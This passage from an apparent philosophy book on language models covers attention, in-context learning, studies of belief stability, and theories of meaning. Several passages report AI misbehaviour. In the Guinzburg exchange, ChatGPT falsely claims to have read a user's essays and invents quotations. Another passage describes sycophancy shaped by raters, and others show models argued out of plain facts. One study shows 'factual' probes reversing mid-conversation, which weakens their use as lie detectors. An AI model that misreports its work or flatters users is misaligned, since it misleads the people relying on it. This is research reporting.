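If the sentence contains "loan" instead of "river", the scores are again equal and "bank" becomes (0.5, 1.5). The same word therefore has a vector nearer to water in one sentence and nearer to money in the other. If both "river" and "loan" are present, each of the three words gets a weight of ⅓ and "bank" stays at (1, 1), which may be right for a sentence about a loan to mend a river wall.

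In a real model the words have separate vectors for the separate jobs. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the formula as

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Each row of *Q* is a word's "query", each row of *K* a "key" and each row of *V* a "value". The model computes all three by multiplying the word's current vector by tables of weights. It calculates each score from a query and a key, and uses the scores to mix the values. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large. A model runs many of these calculations side by side, each with its own tables, so one may link a verb to its object while another links a pronoun to a name.

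The model also repeats this process in many layers, and the output of each layer is the input to the next. Even in the toy case, repetition strengthens the reading of "bank" as a river bank, because a slight shift towards that reading in the first pass gives "river" more weight in the second. The first pass also moves "river" slightly, from (2, 0) to (1.88, 0.12), because "bank" affects it. In the second pass, "river" scores 2.88 against the new vector for "bank", while "bank" scores only 2.5 against itself. So "river" now gets a weight of 0.59, and "bank" moves further, to (1.73, 0.27).

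Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, fed sentences to the language model RoBERTa one word at a time and recorded how far each earlier word's vector moved when a new word arrived. They used garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", where a reader takes "man" for a noun and has to start again. The vectors were disturbed near the point where readers go wrong, and then recovered. A program trained on the sequences of movements could distinguish these sentences from clearer versions almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell sharply when Storer and Zimmerman shuffled the order of the movements. So the order in which context arrives affects the representation. Gabora and Aerts's model of concepts predicts this, but their questionnaire could not test it.

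The mechanism also fits both sides of the dispute about concepts. The model starts from the same stored vector for "bank" in every sentence, as Machery's defaults would predict, and then builds a new one for the occasion, as Casasanto and Lupyan would predict. A system can evidently start from a fixed representation and still build a new one each time.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists "cheese, fromage; dog, chien; house", most models will continue with "maison", even without an instruction to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, so what it has "learned" lasts only while the examples remain in the text it is processing.

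A few lines of context can greatly change a language model's answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights. With an empty prompt, it answered 99 per cent of a set of general factual questions correctly. When they told it that it was opposite day and added two sample questions with reversed answers, one affirming that the Earth is larger than the sun, its accuracy fell to 11.8 per cent. The model was following the instructions in the prompt, as a child would.

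### When the direction for "factual" reverses

More surprisingly, the vectors inside the model reversed too. Many researchers hope to read a model's state from its vectors, because some directions in the vector space seem to match ideas such as "true" and "false". To find such a direction, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model yes/no questions like "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", pairing each question with each answer, and recorded the model's vector at the word "yes" or "no". They fitted a logistic regression on nine-tenths of the questions to find the direction that best separates factual answers from false ones, and kept the rest for testing. For each question they subtracted the false answer's score along this direction from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences. The total is positive if the direction sorts the answers correctly and negative if it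 sorts them the wrong way round.

On opposite day the total turned negative. The direction may simply have tracked the answer the situation called for, which in ordinary conversation is the factual one. So Lampinen and colleagues fitted it again with opposite-day examples included, to get a direction that marked factual answers whether or not the prompt called for them.

They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The improved direction still sorted answers to general questions roughly as before, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious feelings), for which they counted "no" as the factual answer. The table shows how often the model's answers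 agreed with theirs.

| Questions about | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The reversal doesn't show that Gemma came to believe in chakras. The effect was similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or Lampinen and colleagues had pasted it in. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects changed it much less. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role the conversation sets up. On this reading, the direction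 marks something like "true according to whoever is speaking now", which matches "true" for most speakers on most subjects.

The experiment covered only a few conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues say that asking the question may itself shift the vectors. Still, the results count against the common practice of finding a direction for "factual" in short prompts and then using it as a lie detector in long ones. This practice assumes that the direction keeps the same meaning, but the meaning can change within a single conversation. Pushing the vectors along such a direction to steer the model sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. The effects were weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion weights and slight in one with 4 billion, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

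### How far a model's answers hold

Other researchers have studied a model's answers instead of its vectors, asking whether the answers stay the same after a long context. They usually call these answers beliefs, without settling whether a model has beliefs in the sense that people do.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to the same questions before and after a task. Some models spent ten rounds debating a moral or safety question with another model, or hearing one side of it. Others read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, or did their own research on them, before answering 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed sides.

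| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The first two columns come from different questions than the last two. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which the models already disagreed, so the large figures are for disputed questions. It is also not odd for a reader to change an opinion after 80,000 words. Newer models have since replaced all of the ones tested, and we can't assume that the figures apply to them.

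Geng and colleagues also tested whether the sentences most relevant to a survey question caused the change in a model's answer. They used a program to find the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the question, and blanked them out to see whether the change shrank. With conservative texts, Grok 4 had changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases, and it still did so in 90 per cent after they removed the 200 closest sentences. For other texts and numbers of sentences, the change sometimes shrank and sometimes grew. They conclude that the framing of the whole text caused the change. They admit that each figure rests on about 30 cases and that closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to relevance. Still, their list of what ought to matter was sensible, and it did not explain the effect.

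In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire, designed for people, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Starting the prompt with "You are a philosopher" or "You are an AI agent" did not change the scores, and "You are a tax accountant" changed them only a little. A 171-word prompt describing a contemplative outlook had a clearer effect. Perhaps this is because a description of an outlook gives a model much more information relevant to whether the world is good than a job title does.

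In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to argue models out of five plain facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, because disputed and general questions may seem a poor test of stability. They drew on the idea, defended by Wittgenstein and others, that people hold some beliefs so firmly that they judge evidence by them. For example, someone who can't answer a clever argument that he has no hands will conclude that the argument contains a mistake. They challenged each model 20 times in a single conversation. Some challenges appealed to friendship ("trust my judgment rather than yours"), and others argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything.

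All eight models from October 2025 gave in at least once, usually within three to eight turns. Some of their eight successors from February 2026 resisted the appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with them, but arguments about knowledge eventually persuaded these models too. A model would concede that its confidence was only statistical, and then that it couldn't be sure the Moon landings happened.

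Sokol and colleagues set a severe test, counting a model as giving way if it either accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in any one of five runs. They had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would hold out for 20 rounds. They also observe that no model, at the point of giving way, kept the fact while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, but this follows from their definition, since a model that kept the fact would not have given way. They do show that a conversation could lead these models to give up a fact that thousands of other facts depend on.

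Made-up statements in the context can also lead a language model to stop calling true statements true, even without any argument against them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements before a question about a true statement, such as that Surat is in India. Some lists contained invented places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), and others contained places from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom. Across 21 models, the median model no longer accepted about half of the true statements about cities as true after the invented places, compared with 27 per cent after the fictional ones.

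Dies and colleagues also trained a program to separate true statements from the rest using the models' vectors. When they changed which kind of statement the program should treat as true, under 2 per cent of its verdicts on true statements about cities changed. The models never saw the 100 statements in this part of the study, because only the program's training labels were changed. The result shows that true statements about cities have a recognisable place among the vectors, but not that the models kept their beliefs internally while denying them in their answers. It leaves open whether the vectors for true statements move when the nonsense is in the prompt, and Lampinen's results suggest that they might.

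Some of a model's beliefs are also firmer than others, and how probable the model finds them is not the whole story. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally likely, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as

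γ(*P*) = (number of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t*) / (number of other statements)

The other statements are all those that the model doesn't reject, and *t* is the lowest probability at which it counts as believing something. If there are 200 such statements, and *P* stays above *t* given 176 of them, then γ = 0.88. In the 12 models the researchers tested, the median γ was 0.88 for beliefs about cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. They then challenged the models repeatedly. Among beliefs with the same probability, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of 36 comparisons, so stability partly predicts which beliefs a context will shift. The measure covers only the contexts that the researchers wrote down, though, and a belief that is stable in all of them might still change in response to an argument about trust.

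All these experiments put pressure on the models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answers vary without it. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, and the prompts in a family differ in small ways, such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. Each of 18 models tried every prompt several times. The usual score is the chance of a right answer on one try. The paper also calculated the chance that 16 tries, four on each prompt in a family, would all be right.

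| Model | One try right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try, but on average they got all 16 tries right only 85.8 per cent of the time. Some drop is expected because small risks add up. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed independently on 2.2 per cent of tries, it would get 16 in a row right only 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because its failures cluster on a few prompts. They cluster much less by family. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually had trouble with only one prompt and solved the other three every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. So a change that doesn't affect a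 person's task can still affect a model's answer.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Kelly and colleagues kept only families in which at least three of four people had solved the first prompt, and individual answers to those prompts were right 90.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get four different prompts all right only about 68 per cent of the time. Nobody asked the same person 16 times, so we can't compare consistency directly. The models make different mistakes from people, however. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, though people found pictures easiest.

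### Does attention escape the regress?

Dreyfus argued that a program would need to recognise the context to pick out the features that matter, and would need those features to recognise the context. The toy example suggests how attention avoids this circle. "River" and "bank" each help to settle what the other contributes in the same pass, and the next layer starts from the improved result, so neither the context nor the features have to come first. Attention also stops the regress of rules. The nerve cells of Webb's cricket respond to one song without following a rule. A language model's weights similarly produce a score for every pair of words in any text, and no rule decides whether to apply them.

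Attention handles the relevance problem by checking everything. In a model that writes text, each word's query is compared with the keys of that word and all the words before it. A text of 80,000 words has about 3.2 billion such pairs, and softmax gives every pair some weight, however small. Dennett's robot R2D1 ran out of time because it reasoned about irrelevant facts one by one. A model multiplies short lists of numbers, billions at a time, so it can include an irrelevant fact, such as the number of bricks in the wall, and give it almost no weight.

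Attention can find relevant facts in the prompt. A fact that isn't in the prompt, such as that jockeys who fight with owners may ride badly, can help only if training has left some trace of it in the weights. The model doesn't have to search the weights for it, because they all take part in the calculation. But if nothing in the prompt or the training suggests a relevant fact, such as that there is a bomb on a wagon, attention can't find it.

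Shakeri grants most of this. He accepts that attention can home in on relevant features without an endless series of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve. His reply, which follows Heidegger, is that the machine calculates relevance without caring about anything. Softmax puts all the words on one scale, where more weight for one means less for another, so considerations that can't be compared have no place in it. And a model can assign 60 per cent to one interpretation and 40 to another, but it can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. (He offers these as ways of seeing the mathematics, and doesn't claim that softmax is literally a form of human existence.)

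Shakeri openly says that this changes the question. Dreyfus's regress was supposed to show that a program couldn't find what matters. If programs can find it, their lack of care must limit them in some other way. Shakeri says it leaves them unable to ask whether a task is worth doing. Yet some of the newer models that Sokol and colleagues tested stalled, refused or failed a task rather than give up a fact. Shakeri could answer that training had taught them to refuse, so the refusal was one more calculation. That may be right, but then nothing a model did could count against his claim, which would now be about what the model is rather than what it can do.

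Andler's case is stronger when the difficulty is choosing an aim, as it was for the late student in the alley. He thinks that choosing the context well then takes judgement. What a model treats as important depends on which texts people wrote and which answers its trainers rewarded. It might reliably recommend stopping for the man in the doorway, but the model has no appointment of its own at stake.

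Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure how well models find what is relevant. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and gives it ten facts, including that children are playing in the square, mimosa is in full bloom, the trains are late and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. The model must identify which facts affect a visitor's route to the library, then adapt when the path by the café closes and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum. Thirteen models each did this five times, and Oka had GPT-4o mark the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open models scored about 28, and several scored almost nothing.

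Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities to deal with the frame problem. The scores are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o marked its own answers and those of another model from the same company, and no human marked any. Some small models also gave the same answer word for word five times, so their perfect consistency is uninformative. More seriously, the prompt removes the hardest part of the task. R1 had to pick out the fact about the bomb from everything it knew, whereas these models choose from a numbered list of ten candidates. This is a micro-world of the kind that Dreyfus thought programs could always manage. A fairer test would mention the unsafe building somewhere in a long set of documents and ask only for directions.

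### One function and the contexts nobody listed

A model's weights stay the same while people use it, so it computes one fixed function. The same prompt yields the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences, but replies can vary because the program picks at random among likely words. In the notation *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v*, the weights fix *f*, and the prompt supplies both *x* and *c*.

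Even if context-dependence is open-ended, a fixed function can handle a huge number of contexts that nobody foresaw, as a trained language model does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and training can't have included more than a tiny fraction of them. The model therefore can't be looking contexts up. Addition is also a fixed function, and it gives the right answer for sums that nobody has ever done.

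A language model's weights are not a list of the factors its output depends on. We can state the rule for addition and see from it what the answer depends on. We also have a model's rule, as billions of numbers, but we still can't say which features of a text will matter, as Geng and colleagues found when they removed the obvious ones. We can list the input, which is just the prompt, but like Lewis's short list of world, time and speaker, this identifies a context without specifying what in it matters. So there can be a fixed mechanism for dealing with context even if no one can write down the factors it responds to.

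A fixed function can even respond to a factor that didn't exist when its training ended. A model trained only on texts from before the discovery of chlorophyll would lack the sense of "green leaves" that depends on it. But if a prompt explained that sense in two sentences, the model could presumably sort leaves by it. People also learn new senses from explanations, but they can still use them later, whereas the model could use this one only while the explanation was in its input.

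A language model returns an answer for every prompt, but the answer may be wrong, and errors are most likely where a new context closely resembles an old one. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. People make similar mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

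## Whether language models understand or refer

If a chatbot writes that Lisbon is the capital of Spain, most of us would say that the sentence is false. Some philosophers disagree, because only something with a meaning can be false and they think the chatbot's words don't mean anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to the theories of meaning people hold. These theories differ over which circumstances beyond the words give them meaning: what a speaker intends, where the words come from, what connects them with the world, or how someone interprets them.

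Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that can't all be true:

1. Chatbots produce meaningful sentences.
2. A sentence is meaningful only if whoever produces it intends to communicate something.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Sceptics deny that chatbots produce meaningful sentences. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, and other philosophers hold that chatbots do have intentions. Whether a chatbot understands its own sentences is a separate question, because it is possible to produce a meaningful sentence without understanding it.

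### The speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the sceptical answer. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The same sentence can express different things on different occasions.
2. Only the speaker's intentions and related attitudes can settle which thing it expresses on a given occasion.
3. Language models have no attitudes of the right kind.
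4. So the sentences they produce express nothing.

One of their examples is Malik, a five-year-old who is tall only for his age. They think that when his babysitter, Sita, says he is quite tall, her intention determines the comparison class. A model that writes the same sentence unprompted has no such intention, so they conclude that there is no fact about what it has said.

Sentences containing "tall" vary with context, but "The number is even" doesn't seem to, so an argument from such variation can't show that every sentence from a model is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and it is arbitrary which conventions apply to it. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They conclude that a speaker's words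 have a conventional meaning only if she latches on to a particular set of conventions.

Their best evidence that intentions settle the meaning is a case in which a speaker makes a mistake. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most of us, they think, would say that Sita has said something false, although her listeners naturally understood her to be saying something true.

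Stone and Stojnić reply with an example of another speaker's mistake, in which a trivia contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. He loses the point because his sentence is false, so "rats" must have meant rats, even though he never intended to use that word. In their account, the word a person uses depends on which entry in the mental dictionary was active when he spoke, and this selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. The account also fits Sita, whose "bat" came from the entry for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the contestant intended to speak English and that the conventions of English determined what "rats" meant. But then a speaker who uses an unambiguous word needs only a very general intention, such as the intention to speak English.

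A speaker's intentions can't always overrule grammar. People who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. Stone and Stojnić say that this impression persists even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, and they conclude that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to. Their conclusion is less convincing for a sentence with two good readings. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may be poking Phil in return or joining in against Stanley. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence has two possible underlying structures, each of which determines who "him" is. But something still has to determine which structure a particular use of the sentence has. They cite evidence that language models distinguish the senses of a word, but they don't show that a model assigns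 one structure rather than the other to a sentence like this.

Travis's account suggests another answer, since the reasonable judge who settles what Pia says about her leaves could also settle what a model's words say. If a teacher asks a chatbot which of her five-year-olds is tall and it names Malik, a reasonable judge would take the answer to mean that Malik is tall for a five-year-old. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to allowing this when they set aside cases in which a model is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". This exception is large because nearly everything a chatbot writes is a reply to a prompt.

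Elsewhere Hattiangadi and Schoubye are stricter. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can, they say there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and choose the animal because that reading is more likely to teach them something. They call this "ersatz" meaning. But the question and the word "mammal" leave only one sensible reading, so it is hard to see why they don't settle what "bat" means.

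They also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson meant. So a text can have meaning even if the machine that produced it intended nothing. However, a language model doesn't copy whole texts, so the comparison helps only if training preserves the meanings of the words the model puts into new sentences.

The premise that models lack the right attitudes concerns implicit intentions and knowledge, not conscious plans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker implicitly intends to say something if her thought explains her words, and implicitly knows what words mean if she has a system of concepts that corresponds to them. They argue that models fail even this test. A program first cuts a text into tokens, many of which aren't meaningful units, and it gives "bat" the same number whichever bat the writer meant. The same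 type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and it cannot know that its data are language. Engineers also train it only to predict tokens.

The point about "bat" is true only of the input. As the example of "river" and "bank" showed, attention gives a word different vectors in different contexts. Stone and Stojnić describe how training would push the vectors for "racket" one way when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way when "din" and "banging" are. A network trained on proteins has different weights from one trained on text, so what they have in common shows little about what either has learned. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that it does nothing else.

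If a model has separate states for the two meanings of "bat", and these states explain what it writes next, it comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition. They can answer that a state that only tracks which words occur near "bat" is not a concept of a bat. But then the model's problem is that nothing connects its states with bats, rather than that it lacks intentions in particular.

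### The history of the words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for the connection between words and what they refer to in the history of the words. They imagine ants whose tracks in sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message containing the same sentence from Luke, who knows about Peano only from a one-sentence article making the same claim. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has still said something about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything. His beliefs can't explain why his word refers to Peano, since his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

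This answers the worry that a model learns only from strings of symbols, and that nobody could work out what the symbols stand for from the symbols alone. The strings have histories too, and these can give a model's words their referents even if the model, like Luke, has no access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the way that Luke does, and they say they have no decisive argument either way.

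They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages, we would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. The case shows that such isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human with intentions, so the case can't show whether referring with a name requires intentions.

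Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that history matters, but agree with the philosopher Saul Kripke that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor, although she got the name from people who did. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need a minimal intention to conform to her community's use, such as a small child has, and leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that we couldn't tell from such a general intention which sense of "bat" a speaker was using.

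The aardvark example shows that borrowing a name must differ from giving it to something new, but the difference need not be an intention. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Steffen Koch that engineers build models to reproduce patterns of past use, and that this design secures the continuity that intentions secure in people. This seems right for names that a model takes from its training texts, but it can't explain new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although it had no history of use. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a reason to attribute an intention to GPT-4. Stone and Stojnić disagree, arguing that if a friend who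 had muddled his French history wrote the same text while thinking of Paul Barras, it would still be about Robespierre. This is plausible for a name that comes with a description, since the description determines the person.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also propose a thought experiment to test whether models are sensitive to meaning. They imagine that a model's training texts were written by speakers of English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and that these texts have the same statistics as ours. The model would learn the same weights, so they conclude that it responds only to statistics. But people write about what they see and do, so texts with such different meanings could match ours only if the writers' world were very different too. The example then resembles Twin Earth, and Putnam didn't infer that the two Oscars' words refer to nothing. The thought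 experiment may show that a model doesn't grasp what its words are about, but it doesn't show that the words are about nothing.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that philosophers have built too much of human psychology into their theories of reference. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) they propose that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information from its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of a model's information about the name, then a model writing to a customer called Muhammad about his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule that permanently gives each name one referent, but it is less of a problem if the rule also covers the prompt, where the name comes from the customer.

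Their other objection, that most effects don't represent their causes, is harder to answer. A theory of reference therefore needs something besides a causal chain, and the obvious candidate is a function.

### Contact with the world

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, and illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" stand for.

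Asking for advice about a bear attack is no longer a good test of machines. Chatbots answer such questions sensibly, having learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange. This doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since a model could give good advice without knowing what its words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller were asking whether a system can *learn* what words refer to, which is different from whether its words refer. Even if the octopus knows nothing about coconuts, its word "coconut" might refer to them, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano.

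Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's internal states, as well as its words, could be about the world. According to Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, they set two conditions. The system must have a causal link to the world that carries information, and it must have a function that involves the world, much as a frog's visual system has the function of helping it catch prey. They think models meet the causal condition. A model gets its information about Birmingham from people's texts, but we get ours about Aristotle the same way.

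The other condition is harder to meet, since engineers first train a model to predict the next word, which is a task about text. Mollo and Millière point to later training, in which engineers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. People rate the answers partly for accuracy, which favours internal states that help the model get the world right. Grindrod reports two further suggestions from Mollo and Millière, that examples in a prompt may set a standard of correctness and that records of games may teach a model the rules. Millière and Buckner conclude that a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and that having them would not be enough.

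Grindrod objects that this later training is a fairly marginal step. Models such as GPT-3 were impressive without it, so it would be odd if the training made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. But what a state is for doesn't depend on how much a change improves performance. Dennett's drinks machine detected quarter-balboas just as well before anyone in Panama chose it for that job, but detecting them became its function only once it was chosen.

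The raters' preferences pose a bigger problem for Mollo and Millière. According to Stone and Stojnić, non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that would disappoint the user. If so, the ratings may select for states that help to please people. Accurate answers often please people, but not always. This resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state is about food or about small dark moving things. Accuracy and approval both belong to the history that shaped the model, and Mollo and Millière have to explain which of them determines what the model's states are about.

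There is some evidence that training on text alone can produce states that stand for something else. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could then read the state of the board from the model's vectors. When they changed the vectors to represent a flipped piece, the model's next moves became legal on the changed board. Later work suggested that the model relied on many local, sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather than a single consistent map. An Othello board has only 64 squares, and it is more controversial whether models of ordinary language use similar maps of the real world.

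Grindrod thinks we should apply theories of linguistic meaning to models, not theories of mental content. He borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. People who knew Aristotle could add to what their community associated with his name. The rest of us are only consumers of the name, but we still refer to Aristotle. Models would be consumers of every name, and would depend on people to keep the words connected with things.

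His other source is Millikan, whose theory of content he applies to words. In her view, a word survives because it is useful to both speakers and hearers, and its meaning comes from that history, whatever a particular speaker has in mind. A token belongs to the history if the word's usefulness helps to explain why someone, or something, produced it again. The usefulness of "Rome" doesn't help to explain why ants leave a trail that spells it in sand, but Grindrod argues that it does help to explain why a language model writes it. He doesn't think this holds for a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. This line is difficult to defend, because the word frequencies that such a program uses also result from what people found useful. If Millikan's theory covers language models, it probably covers much cruder programs too. That isn't absurd for a theory of what words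 mean, but it shows that a meaningful sentence is very weak evidence of understanding.

Others deny that meaning always needs contact with things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. They think such words get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even "and" has no meaning in a model's output. They argue that the rules for "and" have the same structure as an electrical switch that is on only when both its inputs are on, and that these rules express "and" only if they connect sentences that mean something. But this reply relies on their earlier conclusion that a model's sentences mean nothing, so it adds no support for that conclusion.

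### The interpreter

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever go beyond their earlier question about reference and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Millière and Buckner explain that the argument starts from our ordinary and reliable practice of saying that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so Cappelen and Dever think we are justified in attributing these to ChatGPT too.

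They contrast ChatGPT with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. They say the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but not with current chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) answer that chatbots can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a better performance may only strengthen an illusion.

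Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it was reading "every word", praised the essays and quoted lines from one of them, but it had not retrieved the essays and Guinzburg had not written the lines. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call its replies false only if they meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the replies would have been false if a competent speaker had written them, which is more roundabout but not obviously wrong. On either account, the replies were a bad guide to what ChatGPT had done, so its descriptions of itself can't settle what it believes.

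Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a more demanding test. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

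Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts stated the terms in one of three ways that should be equivalent. A prompt could tell the model to act if the probability is above one-third, describe a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If the probability is *p*, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one-third. Other prompts set the threshold at 20, 10 or 5 per cent.

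Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. For each decision prompt they fitted the rule

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(*z*)

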